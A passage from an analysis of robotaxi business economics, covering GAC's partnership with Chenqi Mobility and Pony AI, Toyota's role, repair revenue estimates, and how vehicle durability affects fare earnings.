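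GAC has a similar arrangement through Chenqi Mobility, a ride-hailing company it backs. Chenqi and Pony AI have launched a joint fleet, starting with more than 100 seventh-generation taxis, according to AAP's *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*. Chenqi has its own booking app, so GAC has a connection to passengers as well as a factory. Toyota has a weaker connection in Japan. In 2018 it agreed to invest about 7.5 billion yen in JapanTaxi, which later became part of GO, but Toyota has no announced role in the Tokyo service.

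Repairs could add 30% to what GAC Toyota and its dealers earn from a 200,000-yuan car. This assumes a taxi needs 0.1 yuan of parts and repairs per kilometre, which comes to 60,000 yuan over 600,000 kilometres. Much of the other work may disappear. Lou said on the August call that Pony AI's taxis find their own chargers and park themselves, and that three people can keep 100 cars running from day to day. In Tokyo, Nihon Kotsu already looks after the depots.

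Toyota's strongest protection against being replaced may be the durability of its cars. Dolgov gave "safety, reliability, and quality" as Waymo's reasons for choosing Toyota. The economics support him, although companies tend to praise their partners in announcements. A taxi that lasts an extra 100,000 kilometres at 300 kilometres a day works for another 333 days. At 338 yuan a day, it collects about 113,000 yuan more in fares, which is over half the assumed price of the base vehicle. The owner still pays for electricity, insurance and repairs, but does not need to buy another car. If Toyotas reliably last longer than competing cars, a driving company would have a reason to pay more for them.

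It is too early to know whether they do, because the first production bZ4X robotaxi left the Guangzhou line only in February 2026. Even at 300 kilometres a day from the start, it would have covered only about 90,000 kilometres by early December.
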